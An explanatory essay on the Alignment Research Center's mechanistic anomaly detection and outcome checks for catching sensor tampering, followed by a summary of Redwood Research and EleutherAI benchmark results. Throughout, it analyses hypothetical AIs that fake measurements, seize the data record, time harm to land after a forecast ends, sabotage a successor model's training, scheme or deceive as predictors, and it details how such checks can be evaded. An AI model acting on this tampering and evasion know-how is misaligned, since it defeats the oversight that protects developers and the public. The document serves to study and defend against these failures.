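If a plan is harmful, a good verdict can no longer be due to the company having done nothing bad. This helps the detector catch the plan only if the predictor's calculation relied on that reason. If building a data centre would never have changed the verdict, then its absence did not help to produce the good verdicts in the trusted set. The detector checks only the reasons for the auditor's verdict, so it can miss other facts that the auditor would have wanted to know.

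The check could catch or miss a reward-seeking model's break-in at another company. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sees no conceptual gap between a model that hacks Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for reward and one that tries to seize control of the US government. He thinks the models only have to get smarter. Suppose a model breaks into such a site and copies the answers to its test. Its answers are then correct for a new reason, and an outcome check should flag them. If it instead steals computing power and uses it to solve the problems properly, the answers are correct for the usual reason, so the check misses the theft.

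Developers can't assume they would notice the theft in some other way. A commenter on the same post complained that companies supervise their best models so little that they took weeks to notice the models were hacking several outside companies.

Blocking tampering can even push a reward-seeker towards harm of this kind. Suppose the toy policy has a third option, flooding the street, with a predicted reward of 0.95. Tampering still scores higher, so without a check the AI tampers and leaves the street alone. If the detector blocks tampering, the AI floods the street, because honest work scores only 0.9. The check makes the diamond safer but leads the AI to harm the neighbours.

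The natural remedy is to measure more, for instance by adding water sensors in the street and monitoring network traffic. Each new measurement adds another kind of harm to f, and the trusted set must then contain good results on that measurement too. Someone still has to decide what to measure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* treats this as a separate part of ARC's plan and calls it the most neglected part of the agenda. The plan needs a function that scores how good a model's outputs are, or perhaps how good states of the world are, and a better detector would not provide one.

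### Harm after the forecast ends

The predictor in the 2022 post accurately forecasts what the cameras will see over the next hour. Suppose the AI seals a timer into the vault door that nobody can remove, set to open the door in 90 minutes. For the next hour, the diamond stays on the pedestal and the cameras show it there. The predictor may represent the timer, but the timer plays no part in why the cameras show the diamond during that hour, so the plan passes the check.

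The owner could run a new forecast every few minutes. After half an hour, the forecast would reach the moment when the door opens, and the predicted picture would start to look bad. This helps only if the owner can still stop the harm at that point. Let H be the length of the forecast, and let L be the time between the last moment when the owner could stop the harm and the first moment when the cameras would show it. Repeated forecasts give a warning in time if L is less than H. Here H is 60 minutes and L is 90 minutes, so the warning comes half an hour too late. If the owner could still remove the timer up to 20 minutes before it opened the door, L would be 20 minutes and the warning would come in time.

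A longer forecast helps catch any particular timer, but another plan could always set its timer to go off after the forecast ends. A well-calibrated predictor's forecasts also become less certain further into the future. If it gives the diamond a 60% chance of being safe next year under almost any plan, the effect of one more timer may be hard to distinguish from other risks.

Some of the worst plans take a long time to cause harm. One catastrophic failure that *A Mike's-Eye View* aims to estimate is an AI sabotaging the training of a newer model, which may then carry out a coup. If this week's measurements are the new model's test scores, they could be high because the model really is capable, and the coup might not come for another year. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano writes that an AI that builds another AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. An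 honest predictor could be just as uncertain, and then its forecast might not contain a clear sign of the coup, however far ahead it extends.

An outcome check assumes some way to tell whether predicted short-run behaviour leads to catastrophe in the long run. The check tests the mechanism behind a forecast, but the owner has to choose a forecast that ends late enough to include the harm. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether ARC's whole agenda makes the same assumption.

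### Taking over the record

A reward-seeker may care more about a number on a computer than about anything in the vault. It could take over the data centre where the owner stores the sensor readings and change them to whatever it likes. According to the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms, if a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, then any successful robot rebellion is also undetectable sensor tampering, because the rebels could erase whatever the sensors had recorded.

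Christiano used this as an argument against relying on tougher sensors alone. That approach would depend heavily on how a predictor generalises from its training data, where the picture at the camera always matches the picture in the file. Christiano preferred methods like mechanistic anomaly detection, which don't need such strong assumptions about what a sensor is.

An outcome check depends to some extent on what its predictor learned to forecast. Suppose one predictor learned to forecast what the cameras capture and another what the data centre stores. Their forecasts match on the whole trusted set but differ on a takeover.

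| Plan | Forecast of what the cameras capture | Forecast of what the data centre stores |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the data centre and leave the diamond alone | Good, because the diamond is there, so the plan passes | Good, because the AI wrote the file, so the detector flags it |
| Take over the data centre and let a robber take the diamond | Bad, so the judge rejects it | Good, because the AI wrote the file, so the detector flags it |

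The check on the camera predictor misses the plan in the first row, where the AI seizes the record without touching the vault. Like the flooded street, this harm falls outside the result being measured. A reward-seeker would be quite likely to choose this plan, since it has no use for the diamond. The owner should therefore run the check on a forecast of the number the AI is actually pursuing, up to the point where the training process reads it, because a forecast that stops at the camera lens leaves out the part of the chain this AI has most reason to attack.

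If the forecast extends to the stored number, f also has to cover ordinary computer maintenance. When the owner moves the files to a new server, the readings arrive by a route that never appeared in the trusted set, and the detector may raise a false alarm. The owner could add examples of such changes to that set. Storing the camera's and the scale's readings on separate machines would also help, since a single break-in could otherwise change both.

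The check has to run before the takeover. Afterwards the AI controls the stored readings, and probably the detector's results as well.

### Whose plans have to look good

Redwood Research's classic reward-seeker wants high reward on the current episode, so any deliberate cheating must get a high reward recorded before the episode ends. If the forecast includes that record and runs to the end of the episode, the forecast for a plan to cheat must show high reward. That reward comes either through the usual mechanism or through a new one, which the detector flags. The check still misses harm that is a side effect of earning the reward in the usual way, as with the flooded street.

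This also applies to a takeover. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes current AI systems as obsessively focused on their short-term goal, and thinks they would take over only if that helped with the immediate task. A reward-seeker that took over to cheat without penalty would have to keep its reward high throughout, and stop people from finding out and taking the reward away. If it smashed the cameras, it would also have to replace their readings. The longer it has to keep up a false record, the more of its plan appears in the forecast as a new reason for good results.

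A schemer needs good measurements only while its developers can still stop it. Christiano notes that an AI that simply wanted developers to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Much of that would be honest work with genuinely good results, which an outcome check should pass. When the schemer attacks, it may no longer care what the cameras show.

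The judge can reject an open attack that falls within the forecast. But a schemer can instead build up resources in places that nobody measures, or prepare something that takes effect after the forecast ends, and it can do either without faking any readings. Waiting is a normal part of a schemer's strategy, whereas a classic reward-seeker has no motive to plan beyond its episode, because no more reward is available then.

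Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives, including reward-seeking, that centre on doing well in training and evaluations. According to the paper, AIs with such motives are notably safer in many ways than classic schemers. An outcome check would probably widen this difference in safety, since it works best on an AI that needs the measurements to look good.

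The advantage depends on the AI caring about the reward its owner thinks it cares about. In its earlier post, Redwood Research warned that people who focus specifically on reward will miss similar motives that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, an AI that cared about its scores over many future episodes would have a reason to prepare something that would raise its scores next month, and a forecast that stopped at the end of the current episode would miss that increase.

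*A Mike's-Eye View* says that mechanistic anomaly detection, if anyone got it working, would cure both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a schemer behaves well until it can gain by behaving badly. An outcome check alone would come much closer to curing reward hacking than deceptive alignment, because a schemer's attack may not require making any measurement look good.

### Asking what an investigation would find

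Christiano suggests a broader measurement for such cases. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked how people could use an explanation that no human can read to tell that a chess AI had stopped trying to win. Christiano answered that people would ask how likely the AI was to win this particular game, and that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. A good mechanistic explanation would include whatever makes trying lead to victory, so the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the AI was not trying.

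To catch takeover attempts, Christiano proposed estimating the probability that something would "look horribly wrong" if someone investigated the incident. This probability should spike when the model starts trying to take over. People could check a single incident by investigating it, but they could not investigate everything an AI does as it happens. ARC hopes to calculate the estimate from an explanation of the model. *A Mike's-Eye View* makes a similar kind of estimate, the probability of catastrophic failure, central to ARC's plan and lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

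With a capable and honest predictor, an owner could ask the same question about a proposed plan. Investigators can look at far more than the pedestal. They could find the flooded street, the traces of a break-in at the data centre, and, if they investigated within the hour while the vault door was still shut, the timer in the door. Each of these plans had a good forecast on the original measurements but has a bad one on the new measurement, so the owner can reject it for its low score without using the detector to search for unusual mechanisms.

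The check can catch a harmful plan even if investigators would probably miss the problem. Suppose, for example, that investigating an ordinary plan would turn up something terrible once in 100,000 cases. A harmful plan that would fool investigators nine times out of ten still has a 10% chance of exposure, which is 10,000 times the normal rate. To stay below the normal rate, the AI would have to fool them more than 99,999 times in 100,000.

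Christiano had said elsewhere that it was "kind of insane" to imagine a successful human rebellion in the modern world that left no trace. The post on distinguishing mechanisms adds that people would only have to decide whether a given record of actions and observations could be the result of tampering. They would not need a sensor that reliably detects a robot rebellion. They could use a very conservative standard and treat as suspicious anything odd that the AI could have avoided.

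Christiano admits that the check would miss an AI that takes over in a way people would not notice even if they investigated. Its plan would get a low estimate, as harmless plans do. A stronger question is what people would find if they shut down all the AIs and held a big investigation at the most damning moment. Christiano thought that answers to such questions would be a huge deal and "get us most of what we want", but that getting them would require solving the core difficulties in alignment. Even then, the approach would be "far from bulletproof", and researchers would have to return to the unfinished work on referring to the causes of what people observe.

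One way to combine the two ideas would be to apply the outcome check to the investigation itself. When the predictor forecasts that the investigators will find nothing wrong, the detector checks whether the reason is the same as in the trusted cases, where nothing bad had happened. If they would now find nothing because the AI has replaced the logs, the reason is new and the detector should flag the forecast. The owner would need a trusted set of thorough investigations that found nothing because nothing bad had happened, including investigations of unusual but harmless plans. Under the ε rule, each kind of harmless plan might need a hundred examples or more, and every example would require a full investigation.

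## When the outcome predictor cannot be relied on

Every verdict so far rests on the assumption that the predictor is capable and honest. The detector examines only the predictor's calculation, so it can't find anything the calculation leaves out, whether accidentally or deliberately.

### A predictor that foresees less than the policy

When the predictor is a separate model, the policy may predict consequences that the predictor misses. Xu could not offer Filan a method for confirming that the two can predict equally well.

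The gap is less damaging than it first appears, because a successful fake has two parts. For example, the policy might propose a plan in which a robber takes the diamond while the cameras play a recording of the diamond.

| Does the predictor foresee the theft? | Does it foresee the recording? | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A diamond on camera, because of the recording | The detector flags the plan |
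| Yes | No | An empty pedestal | The judge rejects the plan |
| No | Yes | A diamond on camera, because of the recording | The detector flags the plan |
| No | No | A diamond on camera, because it is there | The plan passes |

A predictor that models robbers but not camera hacking will predict an empty pedestal, so the owner will refuse the plan without learning about the recording. To get past the check, the policy also has to keep the predictor from predicting the theft. For example, it might close a steel door if it has information that this robber can pick the lock and the predictor does not.

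More training may not fix this blind spot. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano wrote that he was "not nearly so worried" about predictive models that are simply wrong, because developers can train them on the new data. That works if the predictor forecasts a diamond and the cameras then show an empty pedestal. But in the last row of the table, the cameras show exactly what the predictor forecast, so training has no error to correct, and someone would have to open the vault to find out whether the diamond is there.

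A policy that searches for blind spots will find them more often than chance would suggest. Suppose the predictor misses both the theft and the fake in 1% of such plans. The check would stop a single random plan 99% of the time, but if the policy submits 100 different ones, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes. An owner who stops the AI after the first few flags would prevent this, unless the policy can work out which plans would pass without submitting them. Developers would train it to do that if they rewarded it for getting plans past the check.

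The policy's choices may reveal that the predictor is missing something. A reward-seeker picks the plan it expects to score best. Suppose it keeps choosing plans that the predictor rates at 0.6 over plans rated at 0.9, and its choices turn out well 95% of the time. The policy must be predicting something that the predictor misses. But this test doesn't detect the picked lock, because the predictor rates that plan highly.

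### A predictor with a goal of its own

A predictor may also have information that its forecasts don't reflect. The paperclip-seeking network in Christiano's earlier example predicted videos, so it could also be the vault's outcome predictor. It would then deceive by forecasting a safe diamond for a plan that helped a robot rebellion.

The outcome check left out the policy so that the AI's motive could not explain the result. With this predictor, a motive is back inside f:

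predictor(s, a) = the forecast that the model expects to lead to the most paperclips.

This explanation covers the honest forecasts and the lie equally well, so the problem of the unchanged motive arises here too. Christiano's reply also applies. A partial explanation that treats the predictor's decision to be honest as fixed will not account for the lie. As with a policy, this works only if the predictor had almost never lied before and its decision to be honest is a separate step in the calculation.

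The explanation must also not take the model's honesty for granted. In 2025, ARC expected to treat some facts about a model as brute regularities that need no further explanation, such as a chess program's estimate that a queen is worth nine pawns. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano recalls that this was frightening because "the model tells the truth" could be treated as a brute regularity too. A detector that accepted it would never check when the model might stop telling the truth.

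As of 2026, ARC holds that an explanation must account for everything that happens inside a purely computational system. It may take facts as given only if they concern the outside data, and it should prefer simple ones. For example, it can assume that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", which is a simple fact. But it should derive the claim that a model always behaves nicely from the model's workings, because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano feels fairly confident about this but has not tested it, because ARC would first need to explain networks in purely computational settings.

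The predictor could also deceive by making good plans look bad, which the detector would miss because it examines only forecasts that look good. Suppose the planner considers ten plans that would all protect the diamond, and the tenth also sends equipment to a warehouse, which serves the predictor's goal. The predictor can forecast an empty pedestal for the first nine and forecast the tenth accurately. The judge rejects the first nine, and the tenth passes because its picture really does come from the diamond. Nobody carries out the rejected plans, so their false forecasts go undiscovered. An owner could guard against this by trying out a random sample of rejected plans, with a glass stone on the pedestal instead of the diamond.

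A predictor whose only goal was accurate forecasts would be a milder problem. It might still favour plans with predictable results, and a recording is easier to predict than a live camera. It could therefore steer the planner towards the recording by forecasting bad results for the walls. But the predictor would have to represent the recording to forecast it accurately, so the detector could still flag the plan.

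### A second AI and a third

Having a second AI watch a predictor that might be deceptive invites a regress, which Charlie Steiner raised in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. Steiner argued that either the second AI needs a third to inspect it, or people presumably understand how to build reasoning systems well enough to do without the second.

Christiano replied that the detector is a search for explanations, not another agent. It looks first for an explanation of the trusted set, then for a partial explanation that fails on the new case. Both searches are problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly even when they are hard to find. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the answer. Likewise, a false explanation from an untrusted program would fail the check. Christiano agreed that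 the danger of deception would return if ARC used the same AI techniques for the search as for the original task, and wrote that training a second AI to say whether something is weird "doesn't sound like progress".

This reply is more convincing for plans that the detector flags than for plans that it passes. The detector flags a plan when the search finds a partial explanation that fits the trusted set but not the plan, and a computer can check both claims. It passes a plan when the search finds no such explanation, which leaves nothing to check. A weak search program could pass a fake by stopping too early, and a hostile one could do so on purpose. The owner could test the program on planted fakes. Running several independently written programs would also help, since only one of them needs to find an explanation to flag a plan.

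The search for explanations may not be feasible. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* found no simple intuitive reason to expect that it would be. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment of parameters that trains the networks. He puts the odds that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC now hopes to learn a single explanation of about the same size while the network trains.

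An explanation like this would not be an agent, because nothing would reward it for what happens in the vault. But it would be a very large learned object that no person could read. Steiner's dilemma would then depend on how well the computer checks the explanation.

### One result from two mechanisms

Even an honest predictor that matches the policy's foresight might forecast the right picture for both a real diamond and a fake without containing anything that an efficient test could use to tell them apart. Christiano models this with the Fermat test, which passes n if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. The test passes every prime, but also Carmichael numbers such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

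To see why 561 passes, take a = 2. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is a prime that doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. So 2² leaves 1 when divided by 3, 2¹⁰ leaves 1 when divided by 11, and 2¹⁶ leaves 1 when divided by 17. Because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 when divided by any of the three primes, and therefore when divided by their product, 561. So 2⁵⁶¹ leaves 2, and 561 passes. For most composite numbers n, p − 1 doesn't divide n − 1 for every prime factor p. For example, 15 = 3 × 5, but 5 − 1 = 4 doesn't divide 14, and 2¹⁵ leaves 8 instead of 2 when divided by 15.

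Primes and Carmichael numbers n both satisfy the same condition, that p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. The prime 563 meets it trivially, because its only prime factor is itself and 562 divides 562. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, the numbers 2, 10 and 16 must each divide 560. An explanation that gave only the shared condition would treat the two cases as one mechanism.

There are only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes, so a number that passes the test for every a is almost always prime. But the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms warns that this may no longer hold when someone searches for a number with an extra property. Suppose the number must be a multiple of 7 between 100 and 10,000. No prime qualifies, but the Carmichael numbers 1,729, 2,821, 6,601 and 8,911 do. Similarly, in the five-lever vault, if a robber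 is coming and the owner asks for a plan that turns on both sensors for at most two dollars, the only plan available is tampering.

Christiano calls this an extremely weird situation when it concerns people instead of numbers. In some sense the predictor "doesn't know" whether the smiling faces on camera are real, and it couldn't answer honestly. Christiano was reluctant to accept that this is not an alignment failure while "knowledge" remains such a vague concept, because a competent AI would still be taking creative actions that disempower humanity.

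### What the stronger tests show

Primality is not a case of inseparable mechanisms, because better tests exist. The Rabin-Miller test shows that 561 isn't prime from the remainder of 67 that appears partway through the calculation. A second test, a randomised version of AKS, replaces a with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, the coefficients of (a + X)ⁿ leave the same remainders as those of aⁿ + Xⁿ when divided by n, because n divides every coefficient between the first and the last. For n = 561 and a = 1, the coefficient of X³ is 29,269,240, which leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so 561 isn't prime. Writing out every term would take far too long for large numbers, so the test keeps the expression short by treating some small power of X as 1.

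Christiano gave another example in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. The determinant of a grid of numbers can be zero either because all the products in it are zero or because non-zero products cancel. For a 2 × 2 grid with top row p, q and bottom row r, s, the determinant is ps − qr. With rows 2, 0 and 4, 0, both products are zero. With rows 2, 3 and 4, 6, both products are 12, so they cancel. To tell the cases apart, one can replace every non-zero entry with a random number and recalculate. The first determinant stays at zero, and the second almost certainly doesn't.

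In December 2022, Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell which one had produced a given result. That is some evidence for a general principle, but he still gave only about a 20% chance that a sufficient one exists. Such a principle would be a striking claim about every possible calculation, with implications for number theory and much else. Counterexamples are also hard to search for or recognise without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

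A better test is also useful only if someone can find it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for years before finding a robust one in the 1970s. A training process might arrive at something like the Fermat test and never reach the stronger version. Christiano would be more optimistic if the extra instructions that turn the weak test into a strong one were shorter than the weak test itself, such as a note on which parts to randomise. A search that could find the original would then have a reasonable chance of finding the extension. He thought this plausible for AKS but had no such method. Even then, one of the two tests might be much easier for gradient descent to learn.

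Deliberate scrambling is a harder case. Suppose a program outputs 1 if either A or B is true, and someone rewrites it so that nobody can follow it. A test that separates A from B still exists, because one could unscramble the program and look, but finding that test may be hopeless. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), most cryptographers believe that any algorithm can be scrambled this way, including one inside a neural network. ARC's workaround is to watch training and record new structure as it forms. An owner who downloads a finished predictor would not have that record.

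### Making tampering require intent

If some mechanisms can't be separated, switching methods would not help much. The Alignment Research Center post argues that training a model to answer questions honestly would fail, because training can't teach a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw. Studying the network's internals would fail for the same reason. Christiano adds that such problems may stay manageable for a long time, perhaps even with fairly superhuman systems.

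One fallback is to protect the sensors so well that fooling them is harder than doing the job. Other AIs could help design the sensors and look for their weaknesses, so people would not have to outwit the most capable systems alone. But Christiano finds it "really scary" to imagine a world where only the balance of physical power stops the most capable AIs from tampering.

A less demanding goal is to ensure that nobody can fool the sensors by accident. A predictor that confuses real and fake diamonds then does no harm unless something proposes actions that are more likely than random ones to tamper with the sensors. Any competent proposer will raise that likelihood slightly, since it does everything more effectively than random actions do. The sensors therefore also have to withstand a competent proposer that isn't trying to tamper with them.

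Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random action fools the sensors once in a trillion attempts, a proposal aimed at the task does so once in a million, and a proposal aimed at tampering does so once in ten. The planner ranks 1,000 proposals for each decision. If they are random, at least one fools the sensors in about one decision in a billion. If they are aimed at the task, this happens in about one decision in a thousand, which may still be too often. If they are aimed at tampering, it happens in almost every decision.

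The number of proposals matters as much as their aim. A planner that considered every possible action would find the tampering plan, however rare, even if no part of the system had aimed at it. This fallback therefore rules out exhaustive search, which Christiano used as the simplest picture of a planner.

The detector would then have to examine whatever proposes the actions and recognise when it is "trying" to tamper. This is a policy check and has the same difficulty with reward-seekers, so the detector would have to find the step where the AI works out how to fool the sensors. Well-protected sensors should help because defeating them takes more planning, which may leave a recognisable trace, though Christiano was unsure whether it must.

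Another fallback is to require that the AI "knows what's going on". Researchers would define knowledge so that a dangerous AI counts as knowing that it is disempowering people, build a detector for tampering that the AI knows about, and confirm that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to work. Christiano called this a vague catch-all but thought it deserved attention. A predictor that models how a vault's doors, lenses and cables interact may be unable to confuse a diamond with a recording of one. A comparable error occurs when 561 passes the Fermat test despite not being prime, but primality has little internal structure to model. Researchers could monitor whether AIs have this kind of understanding, and could treat increasing difficulty in getting honest answers about what is happening as a warning.

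### Concepts that people don't share

A predictor could model the vault in detail and still use concepts that people would not accept. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Ramana Kumar distinguished two explanations of the trusted forecasts. A person would say that the diamond is in the vault and the cameras work. The second explanation, the only one the detector has, traces how the predictor's weights turn inputs into pictures of a diamond. The two agree on the trusted set, but Kumar saw no guarantee that they would agree elsewhere. The predictor's apparent concept of lasting objects might be a group of circuits that merely behaves like one on familiar inputs. The second explanation could then still hold after the diamond is gone. Vikrant Varma added that a very capable robber might exploit the mismatch.

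Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were as strange as possible, but did not think this failure could happen. The detector needs only one partial explanation that covers the trusted set but fails on the plan. An explanation must also include which internal activations vary together and why that produces accurate pictures; a bare claim that the predictor works is not enough. He asked for a concrete counterexample, in fictional physics if necessary, that started with what was happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed.

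Suppose the predictor has no concept of a diamond and tracks only a certain sparkle above the pedestal. A robber takes the diamond and leaves a piece of glass that sparkles the same way. If the predictor forecasts the sparkle by modeling how the robber will put down the glass, that step does not appear in the trusted cases and the detector can flag it. If the predictor forecasts that the sparkle will continue without modeling the robber, its calculation contains nothing new and the detector does not flag the plan.

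The second version is the last row of the earlier table, where the predictor misses both the theft and the fake. A planner that relies on this predictor couldn't choose the plan because of the glass, though it might choose it by chance. A policy with better foresight could choose it deliberately. In this example, then, the strange concept causes trouble mainly by creating a gap in capability. The argument assumes that placing the glass is a distinct step in the calculation, which may not be true of a real network.

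Kumar's other objection is that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that forecasts a safe-looking diamond for the usual reason while knowing that the diamond is unsafe. If that knowledge automatically rules out the usual reason, no counterexample can exist.

Christiano proposed two tests besides the direct one, which is to look for a model that tampers in a way no explanation can separate from normal behavior. The first is to look for cases where a model intuitively seems to distinguish two mechanisms although no explanation does. The second is to run the detector on real examples of tampering and count how many it catches, once ARC can define and find explanations. Christiano compared Kumar's complaint to judging the third step of a plan before anyone knows how the first turned out. That first step is to define "explanation" precisely, and until ARC completes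 it, nobody can run the second test on the method ARC has in mind.

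## What has been built and tested so far

While ARC works on explanations, other researchers have tested simpler detectors. Most learn what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted cases and flag activity that differs. The experiment closest to an outcome check was done in 2023 with models that were small even then.

### Predicting measurements that someone can fake

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2023) introduced four text datasets. Each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements meant to show whether an outcome is good. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. For some texts, every measurement is positive although the outcome is bad, and the researchers tested whether they could use the model's internal activity to distinguish these cases from real successes.

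These detectors therefore examined a predictor of outcomes, as an outcome check would. The experiments involved no policy; the researchers put the tampering into the texts instead of training an AI to tamper.

One collection of short Python programs is a version of the SmartVault. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and then a protector and a robber act on it. They may remove an object, add a decoy or rewrite the functions that describe the vault. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one faked case, the protector rewrites the code behind the shine and printing measurements, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

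The table gives the predictor's accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Collection | What each text contains | Measurements | Predictor's AUROC on single measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A program in which a robber may take the diamond | Shine, hardness, printed contents | 0.97 |
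| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.92 |
| Text properties | A passage and rules for rewriting it | Three features of the rewritten passage | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a solution and some tests | Whether each test passes | 0.77 |

The trusted set in each collection contains only cases where the measurements match the truth. For the vault, the researchers wrote 29 simple kinds of action that never lead to successful tampering and built 5,000 trusted programs from only these. Another 20,000 programs also used 76 harder kinds. About 8,000 of these 20,000 programs were real successes and 2,000 were fakes, and the detectors had no labels to distinguish them.

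Many of the real successes involved actions that never appeared in the trusted set. A good detector had to pass these and flag the fake ones, although both were new, which is the problem Xu's two-sensor repair is meant to solve. The benchmark therefore tests more than whether a detector notices novelty.

The detectors were much cruder than ARC's proposal. Most were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. "Dirtiness probing" comes closest to anomaly detection. It trains a probe to tell trusted successes from untrusted cases that look successful, in the hope that fake successes will look less like the trusted ones than real successes do. "Probing for evidence of tamper" trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that one sensor was tampered with but not another. The probe is then used to find apparent successes that resemble those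 cases.

Two other techniques are meant to separate how the measurements look from the truth about the diamond. "Probing after concept erasure" removes the direction in the predictor's activations that separates good-looking results from bad-looking ones, then trains a probe on what remains. "Exclusion fine-tuning" withholds part of the untrusted data when training the predictor's overall prediction about the measurements, to make the predictor less likely to base that prediction on signs of tampering.

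On the vault programs, all four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their results section that all four did much worse than a probe trained on the true labels, but they contradict this in their discussion, where they write that the best techniques almost matched it. On the stories, the three probing techniques beat the baselines but did much worse than the probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect.

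Some simpler probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the rest, rating fakes above real successes. The trusted stories came from a narrower set of prompts and used simple language. A detector trained on a trusted set of easy cases could learn the wrong distinction, even if every case in the set is clean.

Dirtiness probing and probing for evidence of tamper also helped somewhat on the text properties dataset. On function correctness, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The predictor there was poor at forecasting test results, and even training on the true labels gave weak results, so there may have been little for a detector to find. Neither dataset includes failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues say makes them considerably less realistic.

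The benchmark supports the idea that a model trained only to predict measurements can hold usable information about whether they are fake. It provides less evidence about a reward-seeker, because no AI searched for the plans. The vault test also left out programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without the diamond. These programs made up half of the generated data and resemble the AI that flips all five levers. The results therefore don't show how a detector would treat a plan that combines a real defence with tampering.

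### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a larger set of experiments on "quirky" language models, which are trained to answer the same questions in two ways. The model answers as well as it can when the prompt names Alice, and uses a faulty rule when it names Bob. On addition problems, for example, the faulty rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36 instead of 26. EleutherAI trained the detector only on Alice cases, then tested whether it could flag the Bob cases.

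In these experiments, the detector examined a model answering a question, not an outcome predictor or a policy that plans actions. They are still relevant because Alice and Bob often give the same answer for different reasons, just as the steel door and the recording lead to the same picture.

EleutherAI explained in its first progress update that its original detector had reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but could have done so by checking whether the prompt contained the word "Alice". The researchers therefore created many Alice-like and Bob-like names and tested the detectors on held-out names, which made some tasks harder. On Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.87.

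Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They took their trusted set from the easiest quarter of the questions and their test set from the hardest quarter. An owner with a trusted set of simple plans would face the same kind of gap in difficulty when checking complex plans.

Each detector combined a set of features with a scoring rule. The simplest features were the network's activations. Others estimated how much each part of the network affected the final choice between "yes" and "no", or broke the activations into a larger set of more specific features with a sparse autoencoder. A common scoring rule was the Mahalanobis distance,

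D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the vector of features for the new case, μ is its average on the trusted set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary there. If a single feature normally varies by about 0.1, a shift of 0.3 gives a distance of 3. If it normally varies by about 1, the same shift gives only 0.3. The rule allows for what is usual, but not for whether the feature affects the answer, which was part of Neyman's objection to simple outlier tests.

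The table shows the average AUROC over all detectors, followed by the best single result, for seven of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | Yes |
| Squaring | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 | Yes |
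| Hemispheres | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 | No |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 | No |

Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. No detector worked on every task and model. Three of Llama's failures say little, because the model never learned to answer differently for Bob and there was no anomaly to catch. The city populations are more worrying. Llama did learn Bob's rule there, but the detectors were close to guessing, although they had worked very well on Mistral. (In this task the correct answers for Alice were all "true" in the easy questions and all "false" in the hard ones. That is an extreme shift, but Mistral's detectors coped with it.)

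EleutherAI had reported the drop on Llama in an earlier update. The researchers had set Llama aside while comparing methods on Mistral, so they could use it to test whether their choices carried over. Llama behaved less distinctly as Bob than Mistral did, which explained part of the difference. But its behaviour was still "unambiguously quirky", and the researchers concluded that their methods might not reliably detect a model developing anomalous behaviour that matters in practice. They made the work a lower priority.

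Detectors tended to fail when the average activations for Alice and for Bob were close together. Johnston and colleagues measured the squared distance between these averages, divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. More elaborate features mostly made no difference. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations correlated at 0.99 with those from a method that used the sparse autoencoder. Detectors that estimated effects on the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, and occasionally worked where the others failed.

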